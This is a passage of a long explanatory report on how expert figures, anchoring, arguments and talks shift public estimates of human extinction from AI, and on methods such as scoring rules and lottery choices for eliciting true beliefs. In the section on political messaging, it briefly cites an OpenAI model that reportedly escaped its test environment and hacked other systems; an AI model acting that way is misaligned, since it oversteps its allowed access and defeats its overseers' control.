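Suppose someone thinks their own estimate is typically off by a factor of 100 and the experts' by a factor of 10. Those errors are two and one orders of magnitude, so the variances are 4 and 1, and the weight on the experts' number should be 4/5. If the person thinks both estimates are equally unreliable, the weight should be 1/2. If they are sure that the experts know everything they know and more, and that the experts' probabilities are accurate, they should adopt the experts' number. The usual weight of a third is too low in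 all three cases, although a person who thinks experts are badly biased could reasonably give them less.

A survey of thousands of experts isn't as informative as thousands of independent measurements. If each expert's error has variance *v* and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average of *n* experts is

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

AI researchers read the same papers and answered the same question in the same format, so their errors may well be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of 2,778 experts' estimates still has about half the variance of a single expert's estimate. Likewise, someone who has already taken the 5% into account should not change their estimate when a news article or a chatbot repeats the figure, but anchoring might well shift their estimate again.

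### Percentages and log odds

So far, a third of the way has meant a third of the distance in percentage points. The argument from imprecise measurements works better with the logarithm of the odds, or log odds, when errors come in factors of ten. On this scale, each factor of ten is about the same step for small probabilities. The choice of scale hardly matters for people who start near 5%, but it makes an enormous difference for people who start with a tiny probability:

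| First estimate | A third of the way to 5% in percentage points | A third of the way to 5% in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | about 1 in 5,750 |
| 1 in 30 million | 1.7% | about 1 in 258,000 |

The last row starts from the public's median estimate for extinction from AI in the 1-in-X form. If a person with that estimate moves toward the experts' figure in percentage points, their starting estimate has almost no effect on the result, since anyone who starts below 0.1% ends up at about 1.7%. If they move in log odds, their estimate grows more than 100-fold but stays far below the experts' figure.

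When a person's estimate rises from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 258,000, the weight on advice is about 0.0001 if calculated in percentage points and a third if calculated in log odds. Researchers who use only percentage points would conclude that the person practically ignored the experts, and so may miss a large change of mind. A study of expert figures should therefore report both weights.

Under Bayes' rule, old odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio is, so no evidence can move someone who is certain that extinction won't happen. If respondents who typed 0% go up to 2% after hearing an expert figure, either they were not certain or they are not following the rule. It seems more likely that they were not certain, given how many people round small chances down.

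### Separating an anchor from advice

Researchers could separate the two processes by showing randomly chosen groups the same number from different sources. A wheel or a die should produce the random number in front of respondents, so that they have no reason to take it for a hint. The results might look like this invented example:

| What people see before answering | Median answer | Share of the way from 15% to 5% |
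|---|---|---|
| No number | 15% | – |
| 5% from a random draw | 13% | 0.2 |
| 5% as another member of the public's guess | 12% | 0.3 |
| 5% as the median answer of AI researchers | 9% | 0.6 |

Here the random number accounts for a third of the expert figure's effect, the layperson's guess adds a little, and the researchers' expertise accounts for the remaining half. Equal shifts in the median from all three sources would suggest pure anchoring, while a shift from the expert figure alone would suggest pure advice-taking. These shares are calculated by subtraction, which assumes that the number's pull is the same in every group. The pull may be stronger when people pay more attention to the source, which would make the split only approximate.

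The experiment needs a second number, such as 40%, from the same three sources. With 5% alone, the experimenters couldn't tell whether people had moved towards the number or become less worried for another reason, for example because hearing about researchers reassured them. With both numbers, they can calculate an anchoring index for each source. The samples would also need to be large, because a random number may have a small effect and answers about extinction vary so much.

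Other questions can show whether the expert figure changed a person's view of the risk or only the percentage they gave. Someone who has learned from the experts should also change how they rank AI against nuclear war, and should give a similar answer in the 1-in-X form. If the figure only distorted their use of percentages, their ranking and 1-in-X answer should not change much. Asking people to resist the influence can't replace these questions, because *Anchoring effect* reports that estimates usually still drift towards the anchor when participants deliberately work against it. Plous suggests considering an equally extreme number in the opposite direction. This may help a person make a decision, but it would give a survey two anchors instead of one.

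### Messages about scientific consensus

Climate researchers have studied for years how expert opinion affects the public, mostly by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden et al., 2015), a study of 1,104 Americans, found that such messages raised people's estimate of the agreement from about 67% to about 80%. Their estimates moved only a little over 40% of the way to 97%, even though they had just been given that figure.

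In their "gateway belief" model, people who perceive more agreement then become more convinced of climate change themselves, worry more and support action more. These later effects are much weaker than the effect on perceived agreement. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments and found an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations on perceived consensus, but only 0.12 on people's own factual beliefs. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 10,527 people. The message clearly corrected their view of what scientists think, slightly strengthened their own beliefs and did not directly increase support for public action.

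Dan Kahan reanalysed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” Illusion* (2017). He argued that people who saw the message did not differ meaningfully from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Repeating a number just after reading it is easy, so the large effect on perceived consensus may partly reflect memory. The later studies suggest that Kahan was wrong to see no effect on beliefs in general, but right that the effect on perceived consensus is a poor guide to the effects on beliefs and support for action.

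The effects may also fade. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) interviewed Americans four times for *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes*. News articles about climate science made people's beliefs more accurate at first, but the gains soon shrank, and reading sceptical opinion pieces could cancel them out. Bare consensus messages give people even less to remember than these ordinary science articles did.

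A study of expert figures on AI should therefore ask people what they think the experts believe and, separately, what their own estimate is, because someone may correctly recall that the experts' median is 5% and still keep their own estimate at 15%.

The comparison with climate change is limited because AI researchers don't agree on the probability of extinction. A median describes a divided group poorly, and campaigners can choose between several accurate messages. One such message, "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance", roughly fits the survey published in September 2026 and contains two possible anchors. If people treat it as evidence, it should pull their estimates towards 10% or somewhat higher, but if they anchor on "half", it could pull them towards 50%.

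## Experiments that show people expert figures and arguments

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young ran the 2024 poll with the 11% median to learn how the public reacts to arguments about AI risk. Each respondent stated a probability, read one of eleven short arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, then stated the probability again. The argument that cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5% was the least effective at raising people's answers.

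Grace found it interesting that the argument from expert opinion did poorly, because people so often cite expert opinion to justify concern about AI. But most respondents had started above the experts' figure of 5%, so those who moved towards it would usually have lowered their estimates.

### The AI Impacts poll

Grace published the poll in September 2024 and describes it as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking. She and Young found the results of the first round confusing and ended up running four rounds. AI Impacts told a reader that they recruited respondents through Positly, an online service.

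Respondents typed a number in a text box, moved a slider or chose a button with a range such as 5–25%. Those who got buttons gave substantially lower answers before they had read any argument. Young suspects that the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees.

People who answered with sliders also changed their answers much more often, in both directions, than people who used buttons or text boxes, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. To Grace's surprise, people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with text boxes, even though someone who moved from 24% to 6% would still press the 5–25% button.

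To calculate averages, Grace and Young replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its endpoints. The 1–5% range counts as 2.2% and the 5–25% range as 11.2%, so a person whose estimate rises from 4% to 6% appears to have moved nine percentage points.

In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points among people who had read a real argument. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 20% to 15% would occur about one time in 15. The main round is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's answers.

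In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their answer, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. A split this uneven between lowering and raising would occur by chance about one time in 80. Answers rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left out the counterarguments, so Grace and Young think the counterarguments caused the fall in the first.

They may be right, but they didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and the rounds may have differed in other ways. For example, 70% of people in the first round changed their answer, twice the share in the main round.

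Lowering an estimate after reading a counterargument can be sensible. One argument on AI Impacts' published list is that AI is like a second species that will dominate humans because of its superior abilities. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. People who had not thought of this have some reason to worry less. A reader suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether estimates would rise again or just stop falling.

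Grace and Young also included a control argument, which they introduced, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's probabilities, but third from the top for being compelling. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that people can tell arguments from random noise.

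The ratings may be less of a problem than they seem, because AI probably will contribute to music production, and a respondent could find that claim compelling without seeing any danger in it. Eight of the ten real arguments raised probabilities more than the control did, as they should, but a random ranking would put the control in the bottom three 3 times in 11.

Some individual answers are hard to explain. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3, so the ratings hardly separated good arguments from bad ones.

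The arguments that raised probabilities most were about familiar human problems escalating: people using AI to impose a future that others would find catastrophic, AI making other dangerous technologies easier to develop, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a new agent with its own goals had the next largest effect. This pattern is plausible, but only about 45 people read each argument.

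### Moving towards 5%

In a comment to AI Impacts, the reader who doubted the 11% median explained the fall by saying that people first overstate their probability, then shift it towards the experts' 5%.

Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on the experts' figure of 5%, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments. Someone who starts at 11% would drop to 9.2%, and someone who starts at 1% would rise to 2.2%. If everyone moved this way, the median would fall from 11% to 9.2% and the mean from 24% to 18.3%.

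In this calculation, a person who answers 11% drops to 9.2% whether they sincerely believe 11% or believe 0.1% and overstate it. A fall only requires that people start above 5% on average, so it isn't evidence that they overstated their beliefs.

Someone who privately believed the probability was 0.1% would also have learned that experts put it 50 times higher. If they trusted the experts, their private estimate should rise even as their stated probability fell. Under the reader's theory, an expert figure could therefore alarm people and lower their answers at the same time.

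A weight of 0.3 may be too high for this poll. Across the main round, 65% of people didn't change their answer. If the same was true of those who read the expert argument, the other 35% would have had to move their answers 86% of the way to 5% to produce an average weight of 0.3. An average weight of 0.1 seems more realistic and would lower the mean by 1.9 points.

Buttons would hide most of these shifts. A drop from 11% to 9.2% or from 24% to 18.3% stays within the 5–25% range, and a rise from 1% to 2.2% stays within 1–5%. So an effect of this kind should show up mainly among people who answer with text boxes or sliders.

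It is also not entirely clear which expert figure respondents saw. The reader quoted the argument with the figure "e.g. 5%", but the version AI Impacts published in its list has "0.4% to 5%". The lower number is presumably the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If respondents saw the range and gave its midpoint of 2.7% a weight of 0.3, an 11% answer would fall to 8.5%.

Both versions call the experts' credence "substantial", which implies that the risk is large, but the number is lower than the one most respondents had just given. Another reader told AI Impacts that an argument citing a 5% risk clearly isn't meant to show that a catastrophe is likely. A respondent who read it the same way could reasonably have lowered their answer.

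### Chance, distrust and regression to the mean

The expert argument's last place could easily be due to chance. Suppose all eleven arguments were equally good, and each led 20% of its readers to raise their answer and 15% to lower it. In a typical group of 45, about nine people would raise their answer and seven would lower it, but the difference would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about four people. The lowest-ranked of the eleven arguments would typically have about four more people lowering their answer than raising it.

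The average change is just as uncertain. If 35% of people change their answer and typically move it by 20 points, the average for a group of 45 has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That is larger than the 1.3-point average rise for all real arguments, and about as large as the fall that a weight of 0.1 would produce.

Distrust of experts is another possible explanation. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how US adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

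This kind of distrust could make people either more or less worried. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless may think their 5% estimate is too low and raise their own. Even people who move away from whatever experts say would raise their estimates if they started above 5%.

If people took the warning for hype, their distrust would lower the probability they state. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 26% of Americans said that AI executives warn about human extinction as a marketing strategy, to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings (Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*). The public may see researchers differently, because executives have products to sell.

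Some people distrust expert opinion because of its track record. When readers of the list voted on its arguments, one was surprised that expert opinion was the least compelling. Another replied that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of human-level AI, and that their forecasts depended heavily on the wording of survey questions. These readers follow the debate closely, so their reasons may not be typical of the public.

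Regression to the mean can also look like movement towards an expert figure. A person who gives an unusually high answer the first time will tend to give a lower one the second time, and the reverse is true for unusually low answers. If the first and second answers have a correlation of *r* and the same mean and spread, the best simple prediction is

second answer = mean + *r* × (first answer − mean)

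With a mean of 24% and a correlation of 0.9 between first and second answers, people who start at 1% should rise to 3.3% on average without reading anything, and people who start at 50% should fall to 47.4%. The rise to 3.3% is larger than the rise to 2.2% that would result if people gave the experts' figure a weight of 0.3.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain a fall in the whole group's average, because the rises and falls cancel out. It could explain the fall only if the people who happened to get the expert argument had started unusually high. But it does make changes among people who started low or high hard to interpret.

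### What the poll's data could show

Grace and Young have published their data, so anyone can check how people with different starting answers reacted to the expert argument. The explanations predict different directions of movement:

| First answer | Movement towards 5% | Regression to a mean of 24% | Warning taken for hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Up | Up | Down |
| Between 5% and 24% | Down | Up | Down |
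| Above 24% | Down | Down | Down |

People who started between 5% and 24% are especially useful for this test because regression to the mean should raise their answers, while movement towards 5% should lower them. People who started below 5% can help to distinguish movement towards 5% from distrust.

Both groups need a comparison with people who started at similar levels but read other arguments. If low starters' estimates rose by two points whether they read the expert argument or the one about music, the expert figure probably did not cause the rise.

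People who answered with buttons started lower, so if the expert argument was moving people towards 5%, it should have lowered this group's answers less, or even raised them. But the wide ranges make such changes harder to see.

About 45 people read the expert argument. If their median starting estimate was close to 11%, fewer than half of them started below 5%. Splitting those who did by format would leave only a few people in each group. The data could therefore reveal a very large effect, but a null result would be weak evidence against a moderate one.

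### An experiment with several expert figures

A better experiment would randomly assign people to see an expert figure of 0.1%, 5% or 20%, or no figure at all. Everyone would answer before and after, and the text would otherwise be the same. With a weight of 0.3, people's second answers would be as follows:

| First answer | After 0.1% | After 5% | After 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
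| 11% | 7.7% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| 24% | 16.8% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

If people move their answers towards the figure they see, those who see 20% should give the highest answers and those who see 0.1% the lowest. If they dismiss any expert warning as hype, all three figures should lower their answers by similar amounts. If they only notice that experts are worried, even the 0.1% figure might raise their answers.

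A news report could correctly say that an expert figure had alarmed the public or calmed it, depending on which average the report used. In AI Impacts' poll, an expert figure of 20% would raise the median estimate from 11% to 13.7% but lower the mean from 24% to 22.8%.

Researchers could run the experiment without deceiving anyone, because individual experts have given figures close to all three. The 0.1% figure is near the bottom of the range that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Researchers could introduce each figure with "one AI expert estimates", as long as they tell respondents at the end that other experts disagree.

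The experiment would also need many more people than the AI Impacts poll. If the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, each group needs about 565 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups. Four groups would need 2,260.

People who are asked the question twice may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. To avoid this, researchers could ask half of each group only once, after they have seen the figure. They could not calculate the weight on advice for these people, but they could still compare the groups' answers.

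Half of the respondents should answer in the "1 in X" form, to test whether people overstate their probability before they see an expert figure. Anyone who started at the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 1 in 30 million and trusted the experts would have to raise their answer a lot after reading "1 in 20". The same expert figure might therefore lower answers given as percentages and raise answers given as "1 in X". If it did, that would be strong evidence that at least one format misrepresents what people believe, or that they have no settled belief.

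No published experiment seems to vary the expert figure for extinction from AI in this way, or to attribute the same figure to different sources, though both would be easy to do. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20% and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. A survey could truthfully attribute "as high as 20%" to Hinton for half of the respondents and to Musk for the other half.

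Many people have now heard such figures, which complicates these experiments. Axios reports that the resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and that estimates of 10% and 20% reached a mass audience in the same week. Respondents who see no figure in a survey may remember one from the news. If their answers have already moved towards 10%, showing them that figure again should have less effect than in 2024.

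Researchers can ask participants at the end of an experiment which expert figures they had heard before. But people who had heard one probably follow the news more closely and may be more worried about AI for other reasons, so comparing them with the other participants would not isolate the effect of hearing a figure.

### Talks, videos and headlines

A longer discussion seems to change people's answers more than a short written argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin and 13 minutes answering the audience's questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

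| People | Raised their probability | No change | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |
| 15 who had heard a little about the topic | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| 31 who had heard a moderate amount | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| 32 who had heard a great deal | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| 10 who called themselves experts | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The mean rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

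The people who knew least about the topic changed their answers most. They may have learned more because the arguments were new to them and not to the others, or social pressure may have made them more eager to agree with the speaker. The survey was anonymous, which should reduce that pressure but cannot eliminate it.

Confidence rose too, especially among newcomers. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate went from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident even when the speaker is wrong, so the increase doesn't show that the new estimates were better.

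Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answers, and Kestin and Soares consider this weak evidence of a real trend. They suggest that experts may have been more impressed by some of Kestin's objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier AI.

The audience's answers rose even though Kestin had prepared counterarguments for the conversation with Soares. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, counterarguments seem to have lowered respondents' answers. Soares could reply to the objections in person, while the poll's respondents saw them without a reply. The contrast in results fits the suggestion to add responses to the counterarguments, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

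The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk it evaluated. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk didn't convince them, the results for those who stayed would exaggerate its effect.

An older study also found a fairly large rise. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed videos or news articles about AI to 500 people in the US and the Netherlands. The average probability they gave for human extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Everyone saw some warning about AI and then answered the same question again, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

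Georgiadis also counted how many participants became more aware of the risk. One of her measures counted participants who raised their percentage as more aware and those who lowered it as unaffected. By that rule, the arguments in AI Impacts' main round would have raised awareness in 20% of people, even though 15% lowered their percentage. The average change is more informative because it includes both increases and decreases.

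Readers of this study disagreed about why a CNN clip with the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective. One thought Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain it. Another pointed to the smooth presentation of James Barrat, who also appeared in the clip. Researchers would have to present the same words under different names to separate the effect of a famous name from that of a good performance.

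Experiments with a control group have found smaller effects. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed mainly in content.

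Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophes by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect in the third experiment was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

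The question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so these ratings are not probabilities of extinction. A person may well think that AI could kill everyone but probably won't, and the headlines may have convinced some people that a catastrophe is possible without making them think it likely. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each.

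The experiments mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who saw headlines about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference that fell just short of significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher.

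Existential risk narratives can still distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals, because a government can pass only so many laws in a year, while a survey respondent can be concerned about many risks at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how such warnings affect funding, regulation and political agendas.

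### Effects on concern and political action

Some studies test which messages would make people act, rather than which raise the probability they give to extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the US in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which wording would best move people to act, for example by signing a petition or getting in touch with a representative.

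Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and those about jobs and children scored highest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method only ranks messages against each other. One of the 18 messages would come last whether all of them or none of them would lead people to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone signed anything. With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

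People who choose a message about jobs may still think extinction is quite likely. They may think they can do more about employment law, or care more about a harm that could reach their own family next year. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to relate to unprecedented dangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

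A campaign can talk about both jobs and extinction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then recommends moving to emerging problems, using the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophes.

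Engagious says this sequence appeals to men and women of both ideologies. But focus groups are small, and only a comparison with randomly ordered messages could show that the order matters.

Studies tend to find large effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. In AI Impacts' main round, by contrast, only 35% changed their probability at all.

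People may report a change because they want to please the researcher or feel they ought to have learned something. They may also become more concerned without changing their estimate, for example because the material made a catastrophe seem closer or more terrible. Asking about concern before and after reading, with a control group that reads about something else, would show how much of the reported change is real.

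In the Harvard study, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% before the event to 85% afterwards. Total agreement hardly changed, from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone had agreed to begin with. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a talk would affect support among people who start out sceptical.

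An expert figure could lower a person's stated probability but increase their concern. Someone might write 24% without much thought, then learn that a scientist who works on AI safety puts the risk at 10%. They might lower their answer to 20% but worry more, because they now know that someone who understands the technology takes the danger seriously. Axios compares a 10% estimate to hearing from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would not be reassured by that figure, even if they had guessed a higher one.

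The experiment with several expert figures should therefore also ask people how worried they are and which policies they support. A follow-up a few weeks later could show which effects last, since people may forget the number but remember that the experts were worried.

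## Methods for eliciting what people really believe

A randomised experiment can show that a format or an expert figure changes people's answers, but not which answer is closest to what they believe. Economists approach this problem with *incentive-compatible* payment schemes, in which people expect to earn the most by reporting their credence truthfully. Such schemes usually require that somebody can observe the outcome and that the winner can spend the prize, which would be impossible after human extinction.

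### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays people according to how close their stated probability was to what happened. Deducting money in proportion to the error rewards false answers. Suppose people start with $100 and lose $1 for each percentage point between their answer and the outcome, which counts as 100% if it rains and 0% if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely can expect to lose $42 on average by saying so, but only $30 by saying 0%. Anyone who thinks rain is less than 50% likely therefore loses least on average by answering 0%. Eyting and Schmidt (2019) point out in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* that no simple linear rule gets people to report the probability of an event truthfully.

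The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, squares the error instead. If *r* is the reported probability, the person loses a share (1 − *r*)² of the stake if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. For someone with credence *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term is the same whatever the person reports, and the term before it is zero only if *r* equals *p*, so the honest answer costs the least. In the rain example, an honest 30% now costs $21 on average, and 0% still costs $30.

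People who dislike risk may still shift their answers towards 50%, because at 50% they lose the same amount whatever happens. Researchers can avoid this by rewarding accuracy with a better chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with more money. In a version that Eyting and Schmidt describe, the chance of winning for a yes-or-no event is one minus the squared error, so people who want the prize should answer honestly however they feel about risk. Eyting and Schmidt acknowledge that experiments have had mixed results on whether people behave this way in practice.

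The quadratic rule gives people hardly any reason to be careful when the probability is near zero. Someone who believes *p* but reports *r* loses (*r* − *p*)² of the stake. A person who believes 0.1% but reports 2% therefore loses 0.019², or about 0.00036 of the stake, which is less than 4 cents on $100. Many people would accept that loss to avoid the effort of working out a more exact answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend a logarithmic rule, which scores people by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. It is also incentive-compatible, and a false report costs

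*p* × ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

The table compares the two rules if the quadratic stake is $100 and each point of the logarithmic score is also worth $100.

| Credence | Report | Cost under the quadratic rule | Cost under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | $4.00 | $8.23 |
| 0.1% | 2% | $0.04 | $1.62 |
| 2% | 0.1% | $0.04 | $4.11 |
| 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1 million | Practically nothing | Less than $0.0001 |

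The logarithmic rule is much better at separating 0.1% from 2%, but it doesn't help separate 1 in a million from 1 in 30 million. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. A forecaster who competes for reputation can suffer something like that, but a survey company can't enforce such a penalty on respondents. In the June 2023 poll, 13% of respondents said exactly zero.

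Some scholars want a scoring rule that penalizes underestimating existential risks more than overestimating them, because underestimating is more dangerous. But such a rule no longer rewards honesty. If the penalty under the quadratic rule is ten times larger when the event happens, someone with a credence of 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9%. Karger and his co-authors oppose this, arguing that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than change the forecasts.

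The main problem is that nobody can collect a payment after extinction, and no choice of formula solves it. The loss of (1 − *r*)² never matters to the respondent, who can minimise the remaining loss, *r*² if humanity survives, by reporting zero. A survey that promised to pay in 2100 would therefore reward even the most worried people for saying that there is no danger. Eyting and Schmidt's method assumes that respondents have no other stake in the outcome, which is clearly false when the outcome includes their own death.

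Researchers could instead pay for forecasts of near-term events that might be early signs of danger. This works only if people's short-term forecasts reveal what they think about extinction. Rodriguez and Harris report on a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of the risk from AI. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would explain this gap of about 25 points. Learning the answer to the best question would be expected to close the gap by only about one point. People can apparently make similar forecasts for the next few years while giving very different probabilities of extinction this century.

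### Choices between lotteries

Another method lets people express a probability without naming one. A researcher offers a choice between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If 20 of the 100 balls are red and the person prefers to bet on rain, they think the chance of rain is above 20%. The researcher then replaces other balls with red ones until the person finds the two bets equally attractive. If this happens at 30 red balls, the person thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Both prizes are the same size, so the person's attitude to risk should make no difference.

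Offering one choice after another takes time, so experimenters often use a shortcut named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The person states the lowest share of red balls at which they would switch to the urn. The experimenter then picks a share at random. If it is higher than the stated one, the person draws from the urn, and otherwise they bet on rain. With a credence of *p* and a stated share of *r*, their chance of winning is

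*p* × *r* + (1 − *r*²)/2

which is highest when *r* equals *p*. A false answer lowers it by (*r* − *p*)²/2, exactly half the cost under the quadratic rule, so the incentive near zero is even weaker. The shortcut is also hard to understand. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) cites a warning by Holt that it relies heavily on the assumption that participants are rational.

For extinction, the comparison fails because the two prizes are no longer worth the same. Let *v* be the value of the prize if the event happens, as a share of its value if the event doesn't happen. The person is then indifferent when the urn's chance of winning is

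*q* = *p* × *v* / (1 − *p* + *p* × *v*)

For rain, *v* is 1 and *q* equals *p*, but for extinction, *v* and *q* are both 0. Even someone who is 90% sure that humanity will die out should prefer an urn with one red ball in a million to a bet on extinction, because only the urn could win them money they can spend. A bet on survival doesn't reveal their belief either. Both prizes are worthless after extinction, and the survival bet always pays if humanity survives, so people should prefer it to any urn that contains even one white ball.

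The formula also shows a subtler problem with outcomes that people could survive, such as the "disempowerment" in AI Impacts' question. If someone thinks this is 10% likely and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, they will be indifferent at about 1.1%. A researcher who ignored the change in the value of money would underestimate this person's probability by a factor of about nine.

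People may find lottery choices hard to imagine even when the prizes keep their value. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, Dutch cancer specialists tried lotteries but often struggled to picture them because the situations were rare or unethical. The lotteries also took too long for the several thousand probabilities the researchers needed. The researchers switched to written descriptions and a scale marked with both words and numbers, and the specialists then gave 150–200 probabilities an hour.

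Comparisons can still be useful without a prize. Instead of using lightning deaths, a survey could ask whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin (1 in 1,024). It would then ask people who say "more likely" about five heads in a row (1 in 32), and people who say "less likely" about 15 (about 1 in 33,000). Five such questions can place any credence between 1 in a million and certainty to within a factor of two. Respondents never have to write a small number, though the survey should tell them the odds.

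On this scale, the 11% from AI Impacts' poll is slightly less likely than three heads in a row, and the institute's 1 in 30 million is close to 25 heads in a row. Someone who says 11% but thinks extinction is less likely than ten heads in a row has given two incompatible answers, which researchers can detect without waiting until 2100. The first comparison may act as an anchor, so different respondents should start at different points. Respondents aren't rewarded for honesty, so those who want to express anger at AI companies can do so as easily with coins as with percentages.

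### The Bayesian truth serum

If nobody can wait for the outcome, a researcher can score people's answers against other people's answers. The best-known method of this kind is the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist and psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

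information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

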